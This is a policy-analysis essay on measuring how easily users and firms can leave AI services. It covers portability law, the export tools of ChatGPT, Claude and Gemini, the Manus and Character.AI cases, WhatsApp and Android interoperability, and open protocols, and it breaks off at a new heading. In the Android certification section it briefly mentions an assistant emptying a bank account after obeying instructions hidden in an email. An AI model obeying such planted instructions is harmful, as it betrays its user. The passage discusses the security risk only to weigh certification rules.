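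On 27 April, China's planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the agency gave no reasons and that Meta said the deal had complied with the law. Chambers, a legal publisher, points out that the buyer was American and the firm publicly selling Manus was Singaporean, but Chinese authorities had noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the order as the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

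The separation took months. Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems in early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban. According to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, regulators had told Manus that its operations would not suffer once it separated from Meta.

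By October both founders were free to travel again, according to sources cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), and Xiao had been in Singapore for a product launch on 28 September. Investors including Tencent had bought the company back from Meta, and a new funding round of more than $500 million valued it at $4 billion. Its overseas headquarters are still in Singapore, but it is now mainly Chinese-owned, and all 17 jobs it advertised that month were in Beijing.

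The failed exit seems to have done little financial harm to anyone. The original investors had already been paid, Meta recovered its money, and the company was worth about $3.5 billion even without the new funding, well above Meta's price. But a high valuation doesn't show that the owners could leave, just as good pay doesn't show that a worker could quit. The founders lost their freedom to travel during the review and regained it as the sale was reversed. This timing suggests that the travel ban gave the authorities leverage, although Fortune notes that Beijing routinely stops people under possible investigation from leaving.

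The indices would probably not record any of this. Digital Policy Alert files the order under rules on entry and ownership by foreign firms, so an index of outflows would not count it. China already restricted foreign purchases of its companies, so a yes-or-no score for inflows would not change either. Bergant and colleagues leave out restrictions that governments impose for national security, because countries report them inconsistently. This makes sense for studying financial policy, but it excludes the restrictions most likely to affect an AI company.

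A better measure would list firms' attempts to move abroad or sell to foreigners, and record how many succeeded, how long they took and what the owners had to give up. Like a count of refusals at the border, it would miss those who never try. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press expects the Manus decision to deter other American companies from similar purchases, and the list would not include sales deterred in this way.

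China has since written broader rules on overseas investment. They took effect on 1 July and give the authorities wide powers over flows of both capital and personnel, according to CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with comments open until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover running restricted models overseas but exempt access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a restricted model but have much less freedom to move the model abroad, so its foreign sales would be a poor measure of its ability to leave.

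The separation of Manus and Meta also affected Manus users, who had no part in the deal. In August Manus said it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the day it announced it was joining Meta. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reports that Manus cited compliance with regulations in specific jurisdictions as one reason.

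## Measuring whether users can take their data with them

Users whose data Manus planned to delete could keep their work only by exporting a copy first. Data portability is the ability to move one's data out of a service in a form another service can use. Without it, someone who leaves an AI assistant has to teach the next one from scratch, so her exit cost *C* can be high even if cancelling takes one click.

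### Rights to a copy

European Union law gives users some of the strongest rights to their data. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. European data protection authorities read this as including data recorded while someone uses a service, such as a search history, but not the conclusions a company draws from that data. The right therefore covers a user's prompts, but probably not a profile an assistant infers from them.

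Under Article 20, a user can also have a company send her data directly to another where this is technically feasible. This seldom happens in practice, according to *A turning point for AI portability*, a March 2026 article from the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that works with companies on data transfers. Europeans have had this right for eight years, but most would still count as unable to move their data directly under a measure based on completed transfers rather than rules.

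Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring platforms to give users, and any company they authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the users' data. But it applies only to the largest platforms, which the European Commission designates service by service. During the Commission's recent review of the Act, campaigners asked it to designate chatbots too, as the Data Transfer Initiative notes.

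The Data Act covers customers of cloud services, which probably include many businesses that buy AI services. Since September 2025, customers have had to give at most two months' notice to leave, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. Providers may charge customers what the switch costs them until 12 January 2027, when switching charges will be banned. In November 2025 the Commission proposed exempting some customised services and smaller providers from many of these rules under older contracts, but keeping the ban on switching charges.

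### What an AI user builds up

An AI user accumulates several kinds of material, and some are much harder to move than others.

| Material | Example | Main obstacle to moving it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | Six months of questions about a tax dispute | The new service may not accept them |
| Saved memory | A note that she writes in British English | The copy may be incomplete |
| Inferred profile | A guess that she worries about money | She may not know it exists |
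| Files | Contracts she has uploaded | She needs her own copies |
| Instructions | Her firm's style rules | Few, since they are plain text |
| Agent workflows | A weekly task that reads emails and drafts invoices | She has to reconnect accounts and permissions |
| Fine-tuned model | A model trained further on her firm's reports | The provider usually keeps the model |

A firm that loses a fine-tuned model can use its training examples to train another elsewhere, but it pays again and the result may behave differently. The Data Act may not help, because it lets providers hold back their trade secrets. *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (Data Transfer Initiative, 2025) also leaves model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, out of its proposed principles for AI services. The principles do cover personal data that a service uses to customise its answers, which would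 include at least part of the inferred profile.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users move

As of early December 2026, the three best-known assistants differ more in what they accept than in what they release.

| Assistant | What users can take out | What they can bring in | What may not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chats and other account data | Chat files, as reference material | Separate chat threads |
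| Claude | Chats, account data and saved memory | Memory, as pasted text | Chat history from other services |
| Gemini | Activity and Gems (customised versions of Gemini) | Memory, as pasted text, and chat files | Gemini activity stays on Google's servers until the user deletes it |

A ChatGPT export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires 24 hours later, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. Employees with Business or Enterprise accounts can't export their data themselves and have to ask whoever runs the workspace. OpenAI's instructions mention chat history and "other relevant account data" but not saved memories or custom GPTs, the tailored assistants that users can build. Users who move to a second ChatGPT account can upload the exported file there for ChatGPT to consult, but their old chats will not be recreated, according to OpenAI's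 *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*.

According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, individual users can export their conversations and account data from the website or desktop app, but not from the phone apps. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, a community project, examined a real export in February 2026 and found separate files for conversations, memories and projects. In September, 蘇's *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家，記憶、對話紀錄、Skills轉移教學一次看* (2026) found that the link in Anthropic's email led only to a list of further links. To get their chats, users had to open the list in a text editor and paste an address from it into a browser.

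A user can import her memory into Claude by asking her old assistant to list everything it has learned about her and pasting in the answer. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls this feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The method also depends on the old assistant giving a full list. Anthropic's suggested prompt includes a request for the assistant to confirm that nothing is missing, but an assistant that has overlooked a memory may also wrongly say the list is complete.

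Gemini accepts memory in the same way and can also import whole chat histories. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* allows five files a day of up to 5 GB each, and Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting the feature in November. A ChatGPT user can therefore take the same exported chat history to Gemini but not to Claude. Her ability to move depends on what the destination accepts, as it does for a citizen who may leave her country but has no visa for another.

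A legal right to move data does not always come with a working tool for doing so. In April 2026 Google's feature for importing chats into Gemini was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Germans, who have had a right to data portability since 2018, therefore could not use it, although Americans, who have no comparable federal right, could. Google has since extended the feature to British users, as it announced in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

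Users can now move parts of their agent workflows too. OpenAI's *Import to Codex* describes how the company's coding agent can copy instructions, plugins, connections and subagents from other agents. Codex copies only the last 30 days of chats, so someone with a year of steady use would keep only about a twelfth of her history. She may also have to sign in to connected services again and check each agent's permissions, since a rule that stopped the old agent from deleting files might not work in the new one.

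### Sessions that only one provider can read

Developers who build on an AI provider's programming interface face a newer barrier. They used to send and receive text, so anyone who saved it had the whole conversation and could give it to another model. *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), by Earendil, a company that makes tools for AI agents, explains how providers now return material that only the providers can read.

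Some of the data is encrypted reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the provider returns this work as an encrypted block, sometimes with a summary. The developer can send the block back so that the same model can continue, but a rival's model cannot read it. Anthropic tells developers to remove these blocks even when they switch between its own models.

Search results can be hidden too. When the provider runs a web search, the developer gets the answer and some links, but not the full text the model read. If a user then asks a different model to recheck a disputed number in the third source, that model can open the link, but the page may have changed, and the new model has no record of which passage the first one used.

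Finally, the developer may hold only an identifier for a conversation stored on the provider's servers. OpenAI keeps stored responses for at least 30 days by default. Google's newer interface keeps them for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. Developers can turn storage off, but one who leaves it on and saves only the identifier has no copy of the conversation to give another provider.

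Earendil proposes a practical test. Export the session, cut off access to the old provider, and ask another provider's model to continue the work. The new model does not have to produce the same words, but the test raises five questions:

- Can the user see what the model saw and what its tools did?
- Does the export contain everything needed, apart from files she can download separately?
- Can another system rebuild a context with the same meaning?
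- Can a person explain afterwards why the system acted as it did?
- Can the user find and delete every copy on the provider's servers?

Earendil makes tools for working with several models, so it has an interest in portable sessions, and its article does not measure how much worse the new model does without the sealed material. The loss probably varies, because a capable model can often redo missing reasoning from the same documents but can't recover a web page that no longer exists. Sealing also has benefits. It lets OpenAI continue a conversation without storing the reasoning on its servers, as Earendil acknowledges, and makes it harder for competitors to train models on that reasoning.

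Developers can avoid much of the problem by running searches through their own tools and keeping a full log. But they have to do this from the start, before they know whether they will want to leave, so how easily a company can leave may depend on decisions an engineer made years earlier.

### Measuring one user's move

Suppose that Ruth, a freelance grant writer, moves to a new assistant that accepts memories, files and instructions but not chats.

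| Material | Ruth has | She can export | The new assistant can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Saved memories | 60 | 54 | 45 |
| Files | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Instructions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent workflows | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 489 | 80 |

Ruth's old provider could truthfully say that she can export 98% of her items, but the new assistant can use only 16%. Even the second figure is a poor measure of the harm, because she may never reopen most of her chats, while the five workflows may save her several hours a week.

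The time the user spends switching assistants gives a better idea of the cost. If she spends two hours exporting and checking her data, one importing it and six rebuilding her workflows, switching takes nine hours, or $450 at $50 an hour. She may also wait a week for the export. A measure should record that wait separately, because she can keep using the old assistant in the meantime unless the provider has closed her account.

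The most informative measure is how well the new assistant does Ruth's work. She could give both assistants 20 of her usual tasks, with and without her data, and ask a colleague to judge the results without knowing which assistant produced them.

| Acceptable results out of 20 | Without her data | With her data |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 11 | 17 |
| New assistant | 12 | 15, after the import |

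Without her data, the new assistant is slightly better than the old one, though she would conclude that it was worse if she compared only 17 with 15. Her data adds six acceptable results on the old assistant but only three on the new one, so the import kept about half of the data's value. If it had kept all of that value, the new assistant might have reached 18, and she would have gained by switching.

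This calculation assumes that her data is equally useful to both assistants. With only 20 tasks, a gap of two could easily be due to chance, so a reliable test would need many more tasks and several attempts at each. Testers should also repeat it after a month or two, because the new assistant will learn some of what the import missed.

A regulator or consumer group could run a simpler test more often. It would give one assistant 50 invented facts about a fictional user over several weeks, move the account, and check how many of the facts the new assistant could use. The result would not depend on the old assistant's report of what it remembered. Because results differ with the direction of the move, three services would need six tests and ten would need 90. Software could automate most of the work.

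### Evidence from users and drills

Research on how people move their data has done more to identify the obstacles than to measure them. In their June 2026 talk, *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, Borem and Dusseault identified tools that are hard to use, services that do not work together and companies that do not trust each other. Their published summary does not measure how many people each obstacle stops. Dusseault is chief technology officer of the Data Transfer Initiative, so she has both practical knowledge of the subject and a stake in it.

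A low number of exports does not show that few people want to move their data, because many do not know they have a right to do so. Zhang (2023), in *The Paradox of Data Portability and Lock-In Effects*, cites a survey in which fewer than a third of participants had heard of the right. Zhang suggests that people may ignore it because their data isn't what keeps them in a service. That may be true of web browsers and search engines, which people can easily use side by side.

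An organisation that leaves an AI provider may need more than its finished files. *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026), a briefing from the research publication Future Shock, describes an imagined company whose contract with an AI provider has ended. Its software engineers still have their code and the record of every argument about it. The policy team has its finished documents but can no longer explain them, because the sources, rejected suggestions and corrections were in its chats with the AI. Both teams might score 100% on a measure that counted only finished files.

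Zinner therefore proposes that organisations ask a different question: "What can you replace without forgetting how to function?" An organisation that rents all its models can pass this test if it keeps its sources, corrections and approvals in its own records, while one that runs models on its own computers can fail if that knowledge is scattered across employees' chats.

The briefing draws on internal exit drills at Future Shock, including eighty runs with a successor system. Drills are a good method because they test whether work can continue rather than whether a file exists. But one organisation's tests of its own methods can't show how often other organisations would fail. A hospital or a bank could run its own drill by choosing a routine task, blocking the old assistant for a day and giving a new one only the organisation's records. It could then count how often the new assistant repeats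 mistakes that staff had already corrected, to see how much of the organisation's learning was lost in the switch.

### When an export is dangerous

People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, so a file that makes leaving easy also puts all of this in one place. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) points out that in a conflict zone, carrying a chat archive on a phone could endanger someone at a checkpoint. A refugee might need her records to start again elsewhere but be safer crossing the border without them.

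The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a tool called Selective Memory to reduce this risk. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool reads a ChatGPT or Claude export on the user's own computer and flags conversations that may concern sensitive topics like health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, and saves a cleaned file for the new service.

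The tool searches for keywords and patterns, so it will miss some sensitive material. For example, a woman who writes that she is late and frightened may have revealed a pregnancy without using any medical term. The tool's categories may also fit some countries badly, because in some places the dangerous facts are a person's ethnicity or attendance at a protest. Users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, which for Ruth could mean 400 decisions. The tool's makers present it as a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to offer something similar.

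If Ruth chooses to leave 100 chats behind for privacy, they shouldn't count as failed transfers. The measure should include only the 400 items she wanted to take. The new assistant can use 80 of those, or 20%, compared with 16% of all 500.

Exporting data also doesn't delete the original. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* warns that downloaded activity stays on Google's servers, so a user who moves her history to another company without deleting anything leaves a copy with each. Google may also use imported chats to train its models. In a theoretical paper, *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that a company gains power over a user when it can search their shared history and she can't. For example, a customer who disputes a decision may find that the company can cite old conversations she has no copy of. An export would give her the same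 record, but only deletion would stop the company from using its copy. A measure of portability should therefore include whether users can delete the data they leave behind.

### Who gains when data moves

Supporters of portability hope it will help new companies compete with established ones. Zhang argues that it does little for competition, because users take the data they would find inconvenient to lose, not the data that rivals need. Web browsers, for example, suggest long random passwords and store them. A user with a hundred saved passwords has a strong reason to move them, but they do not help a new browser company improve its product. A profile inferred from her browsing would be more valuable to that company, but she rarely sees it and has little reason to take it.

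A stronger version of this objection is that portability can benefit large firms. Zhang mentions this only in a footnote, quoting other researchers who think established companies know better how to use the portability right to build trust and so obtain more data. The concern is plausible, but Zhang's article does not test it.

Zhang's main argument is weaker for AI assistants, because the data a user wants to take is often data a rival can use. A user who asks her assistant for everything it has learned about her takes away some of its inferences, which make the next assistant more useful straight away. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argues that lasting advantage increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time rather than from network size alone. If so, portable memory would help a new AI company much more than portable passwords help a new browser.

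New companies may not need a shared file format. The Data Transfer Initiative suggests that AI could read whatever format it receives, which would remove one of the main technical difficulties of moving data. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) still proposes a common standard for AI memory, partly because users cannot prove that a provider has deleted theirs. Reading any format would not solve that problem.

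Large companies still have advantages, including the money to build import tools and names that users recognise. Researchers could test whether these companies gain most by counting imports relative to each company's size. If a million people bring their data to a service with 500 million users, it grows by 0.2%. If a twentieth as many people, 50,000, bring theirs to a service with 500,000 users, it grows by 10%.

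### When the provider fails

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Its users' chats were among the assets it could now sell, and TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the objections to selling them.

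In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. A company that adult users never chose may therefore end up with their most personal conversations. An export gives users a copy of their data but does not stop the original from being sold, so those who object need a way to delete their data before the buyer takes over.

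The exception for minors protects them from that transfer, but some may lose conversations they wanted to keep. A character is also hard to rebuild from a transcript. Another model could imitate the character's style, but a user who has talked to the original every day for a year would probably notice the difference.

Character.AI's service is at least due to continue. If a provider closed with three days' notice and needed up to seven days to prepare an export, as OpenAI may, some users would get nothing. The wait could also grow during a shutdown, because everyone would request a copy at once from a company that was losing staff. A useful measure would therefore be the share of users who could get a complete copy within the notice period, tested while the company is still operating normally. Users who download their data every month would lose at most about a month of it.

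## Measuring whether users can leave without losing contacts and functions

A complete copy of her data would be enough for Ruth, because she works alone with her assistant. It would help someone leaving a messaging app much less, because they would have years of conversations but their friends would still be on the app. Economists say a service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Lost contacts are part of the exit cost *C*, even when the export is complete.

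Users who switch services can lose functions as well as contacts. A phone owner who replaces the built-in assistant with a rival may be unable to activate the new one by voice or use it to send messages. Interoperability, the ability of separate services to work together, can reduce both losses.

### What students would pay to leave together

The best evidence of what contacts are worth comes from *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), which reports experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and giving it up for a sum between $0 and $200, until the answers narrowed the value to a $20 range. A computer would then offer a random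 sum to one student at each university, who would take part in the deactivation only if the offer was high enough. Naming a higher price could not raise the offer, so students had no reason to exaggerate.

The researchers then described two versions of a mass deactivation, one of which would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. In the first, they would ask all the other participants to leave in return for money, and the student would decide for herself. In the second, every participant would leave, including her. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for current users:

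| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked the others to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Every participant, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to leave the app by herself, but would pay $24 to have everyone on campus leave. The $79 difference measures how much worse off she is without TikTok when others still use it than when nobody on campus does. For Instagram, the difference is $53. These amounts isolate the harm of being left out, which an ordinary survey of what people would pay for an app combines with their enjoyment of it.

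By this method, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform disappeared from their campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. These users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. A platform can therefore keep users by making life worse for people who don't use it. TikTok, for example, hides the comments on videos from people without an account.

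The researchers also asked about map apps, which people mostly use alone. The average student wanted to keep the service even when everyone else would lose it too, so neither a general dislike of technology nor the wording of the questions explains the social media result.

The exact figures are less certain, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of participants. The results also depend on how the question is put. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok when asked directly, but 60% put a negative value on its existence when making choices about money.

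Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. The recruiting company's panel included about 7% of undergraduates at the average college, so reaching two-thirds would have taken nearly ten times as many. Students still put the chance at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The trap was therefore probably larger than measured. A four-week break is much easier than leaving for good, since participants could return to the same account and contacts.

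Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that helps groups take time away from social media together. This gives them a commercial interest in the problem, but the company is also a sensible response to their results, because a student who wishes nobody used TikTok needs other people to stop. Interoperability helps people who prefer a different service but cannot bring their friends. It would not help this student much, since watching the same videos in another app would leave her in the same position.

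### Reaching WhatsApp from another app

Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act requires Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger with rival messaging services that request it. For WhatsApp, the duty began in March 2024 for messages between two people and in September 2025 for group chats, and it will extend to calls in September 2027, according to the European Commission's *Messaging interoperability*.

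A measure based on rules would have counted WhatsApp as open from March 2024. But Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) did not announce the first two services that would connect, BirdyChat and Haiket, until November 2025. In *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing*, a writer for the Swiss online retailer Digitec tried both. Haiket offered only a waiting list, and BirdyChat's link to WhatsApp did not work in Switzerland, which is outside the area the law covers. WhatsApp also leaves the feature off by default, so each contact has to find the setting and switch it on.

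That default protects people from spam and from apps with weaker privacy. But the person who left has to persuade her contacts one by one to change a setting, and until they do, she cannot message them on WhatsApp to ask. The Commission says it monitors how many people use these connections, but neither it nor Meta appears to have published a number.

The share of contacts a user can still reach after leaving is a better measure than the legal deadline. A tester would close an account, try to write to each former contact from the new app, and count those who receive the message and can reply. Suppose Omar has 100 contacts and can still reach 40 of them. If ten close friends receive 80% of his messages, and only two of them are among the 40, he keeps the contacts who receive about 24% of his messages. The measure should therefore weight contacts by how often the user writes to them.

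Group chats need a separate count. Suppose 80% of WhatsApp users have switched the feature on, and a group works only if all nine of Omar's fellow members have done so. If they decide independently, the chance that the group works is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Friends tend to copy each other, so the chance would be higher in practice, but Omar could still lose most of his groups even if he can reach most of his contacts.

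### AI assistants on Android

People who switch AI assistants more often lose functions than contacts. About 60% of Europeans with a mobile phone use Google's Android operating system. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes what Google's own assistant, Gemini, can do on Android that rivals such as ChatGPT cannot. Users cannot call the rivals by voice in the way they call Gemini, and the rivals have little access to what is on the screen or to other apps. Only Google's services can use Android's tool for operating apps in the background, for example to order a shopping list while the user does something else. A user can install another assistant in a minute, but she loses these functions unless she also changes her phone.

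On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features to rivals free of charge. The order is legally binding, but it carried no fine because it explains an existing duty under the Digital Markets Act, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google can challenge it in court. For five of the features, Google may require an assistant to be certified first.

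| Purpose | Features without certification | Features that may need certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Home button; wake word | None |
| Understanding the situation | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context |
| Acting for the user | None | Tasks inside apps; operating apps on screen; changing phone settings |
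| Running the assistant | Google's models on the phone; the rival's own models on the phone; work in the background | None |

Google must open the features in Android 18 by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so that a user could call one for directions and another for work. The user must consent before an assistant gets access.

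Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a post on the legal publisher's blog, counts 13 features in the Commission's April draft and 12 in the final decision, where the Commission lists 11. The totals seem to differ mostly because the two group the features differently. The draft had separate entries for proactive suggestions and for links to Google's own services. The Commission now describes the suggestions as part of context-based features, and access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps as part of tasks inside apps, which reduces 13 to 11. Wolters Kluwer treats the suggestions as dropped but still counts the links separately, which gives 12. The Commission's list is the safer basis for a measure, because Google will report its progress to the Commission.

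That measure is the share of system features open to rivals on equal terms. Terms are equal if the rival's version works as well as Google's, needs no extra steps from the user and does not depend on the rival being the phone's default assistant. If Google meets the deadline, an uncertified assistant will have 6 of the 11 features, or 55%. But it may have none of the three that let an assistant act for its user, so the share should be reported for each purpose as well as in total. An auditor could test the features with a small program that calls each one twice on the same phone, once with Google's access and once with a rival's. Comparing whole assistants would be misleading, since a rival could fail a task only because its model is worse.

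### Who should approve a rival?

The argument for restricting some features is that they create security risks. An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could empty a bank account by mistake or because it followed instructions that a criminal had hidden in an email. A user who taps "allow" can hardly judge that risk. The Act lets Google take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system.

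The objection is that Google would help decide which of its competitors are safe. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the outside bodies that can issue certificates, chooses who hears appeals, and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. Some of the conditions, such as having "advanced reasoning capabilities", are vague, and a regulator cannot easily check whether Google has applied them fairly. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission insisted that a company in this position must not choose who benefits from interoperability.

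The Commission limited Google's influence over certification by requiring objective conditions that apply equally to everyone, barring Google from adding commercial demands, and giving it four weeks to assess each application. Assistants that can act inside other apps, including Gemini, carry security risks that are a good reason to certify them. But those risks do much less to justify giving Google, a competitor, so much influence over the result, because a body that Google does not approve could apply the same tests.

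Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when applications open. A company that applies on the first day should have its answer by 29 May, which leaves about two months to fix any problems before the features open. Researchers could then measure approval time and the refusal rate, but both need careful definitions. If 20 companies apply, and Google approves 12 and refuses 2 while 6 give up after repeated requests for documents, Google could report a refusal rate of 14%, or 2 of the 14 it decided, although 40% of the applicants have no access. Approval time should run from the first application until the features work on users' phones, including any suspensions.

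Outsiders may struggle to collect these figures. Wolters Kluwer notes that the draft decision would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Under the final decision, Google must automatically supply a public version of only the last report on each feature, and the Commission has to request public versions of the others.

### The 2026 review and the cloud

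The Android decision makes it easier to leave Gemini for ChatGPT, but it doesn't help ChatGPT users leave. In April 2026, seven companies, which the Digital Markets Act calls gatekeepers, had 23 designated services between them, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). None of those services was a virtual assistant or cloud service, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper.

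The European Commission decided against changing the Act, including by adding generative AI to its categories. Its *DMA Review* gives two main reasons. Most of the duties had applied for only about two years, too short a time to judge their full effect. The existing categories might also be enough, because the Act already covers AI that forms part of a designated service, and the Commission could designate some other AI services as virtual assistants. Designating them is quicker than passing a new law, but until the Commission does so, users of independent chatbots get no protection from the Act.

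The Commission also declined to extend the messaging rule to social networks. It relied on an outside study and argued that it was too early to know how the rule was working for messaging. That argument has some merit, since the duty to connect calls has not begun. But if few people use the connections because WhatsApp turns them off by default, waiting will produce little evidence about what a better design could do. The next review is due by May 2029, though the Commission says it will keep monitoring demand. In the United States, the proposed ACCESS Act would require interoperability between online communication services, but earlier versions have failed in Congress.

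Many companies use AI models through the same cloud provider that stores their data, so leaving the provider can mean rebuilding both their AI and data systems. In November 2025 the European Commission began to investigate whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that on 25 June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that both should be, although neither meets the Act's usual thresholds for users and revenue. According to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, the reasons included high switching costs and the growing influence of AI tools on which cloud a company buys.

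The final decision has been delayed. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it would come in November. The Commission had still not announced it on 6 December, when *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cited a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the designation was on its way. Once the Commission announces it, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply, so changes for customers are unlikely before the middle of 2027. The Data Act's ban on switching charges will give customers some help sooner.

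### Could AI agents make switching nearly free?

Better technology might make leaving easier where regulation has not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that AI agents will make switching nearly effortless, except for services where a user gains only if others move too. An agent could compare services, export the data, rebuild the settings and cancel the old account without the user's help. For a bank account or a tool used alone, like Ruth's assistant, this could remove most of the work of leaving.

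But the exception is large. Suppose a new messaging app is worth $30 a year more to Omar than his old one, moving takes effort he values at $20, and he loses $1 a year for each of his 100 contacts he can no longer reach.

| Omar's situation | Gain from the new app | Effort | Lost contacts | Result in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves by himself | 30 | 20 | 100 | −90 |
| An agent does the work | 30 | 0 | 100 | −70 |
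| 80 contacts are still reachable | 30 | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Both | 30 | 0 | 20 | +10 |

Omar still stays when the agent removes all of the effort. Interoperability helps him more than the agent does, but in this example he leaves only if he has both. With the agent alone, he would need more than 70 of his contacts to move with him.

Agents might also weaken the exception by arranging for people to move together. Omar's agent could promise that he will move if 75 of his contacts do, collect similar promises from their agents, and carry out the move only when enough people have agreed. Bursztyn and colleagues used the same kind of condition when they made their mass deactivation depend on recruiting two-thirds of a campus. Coordinating through agents could work for a family or a sports club. It is harder for a whole city, because Omar's contacts have other contacts he doesn't know, and each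 person needs enough of their own friends to move.

Agents also need permission to act. The old platform can block automated accounts, and on Android only Google's own assistant can currently operate other apps in the background. A company that supplies both the agent and the service has little reason to make the agent good at helping users leave. With agents, switching will probably get easier quickly for services that people use alone and much more slowly for those they use together.

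### The case for open protocols

An open protocol is a set of rules that anyone can use to let separate systems exchange messages. Someone who changes her email provider can still write to everyone she knows, because all providers follow the same rules. AI services have begun to develop their own protocols. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect assistants to tools and data, and Google published Agent2Agent in 2025 so that agents from different companies can pass work to each other.

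If 10 assistants each need a separate connection to 50 tools, developers have to build 500 connections. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each tool needs only one, for a total of 60. A small new assistant can then work with all 50 tools from its first day, and a user who switches to it keeps access to her calendar and her company's database. Published interfaces also make rules easier to enforce. Wolters Kluwer points out that outsiders can call such an interface and compare what it does with its documentation, and criticises the Commission for removing several references to interfaces from the final Android decision.

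Open protocols have drawbacks. Changing a shared standard takes agreement, so standards tend to lag behind what the best products can do, and a flaw in one can expose every service that uses it. Openness can also attract abuse, as it has with email. Anyone can send a message, which makes spam cheap to send, and large providers have an advantage in filtering it because they see a lot of mail.

A protocol also does not oblige anyone to grant access. A calendar company could support the Model Context Protocol and still refuse connections from a particular assistant, or give its own assistant new functions a year before rival assistants get them. The Android decision addresses this delay for the 11 features it covers by requiring Google to give rivals any new function as soon as its own services have it.

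## Measuring dependence on one AI provider

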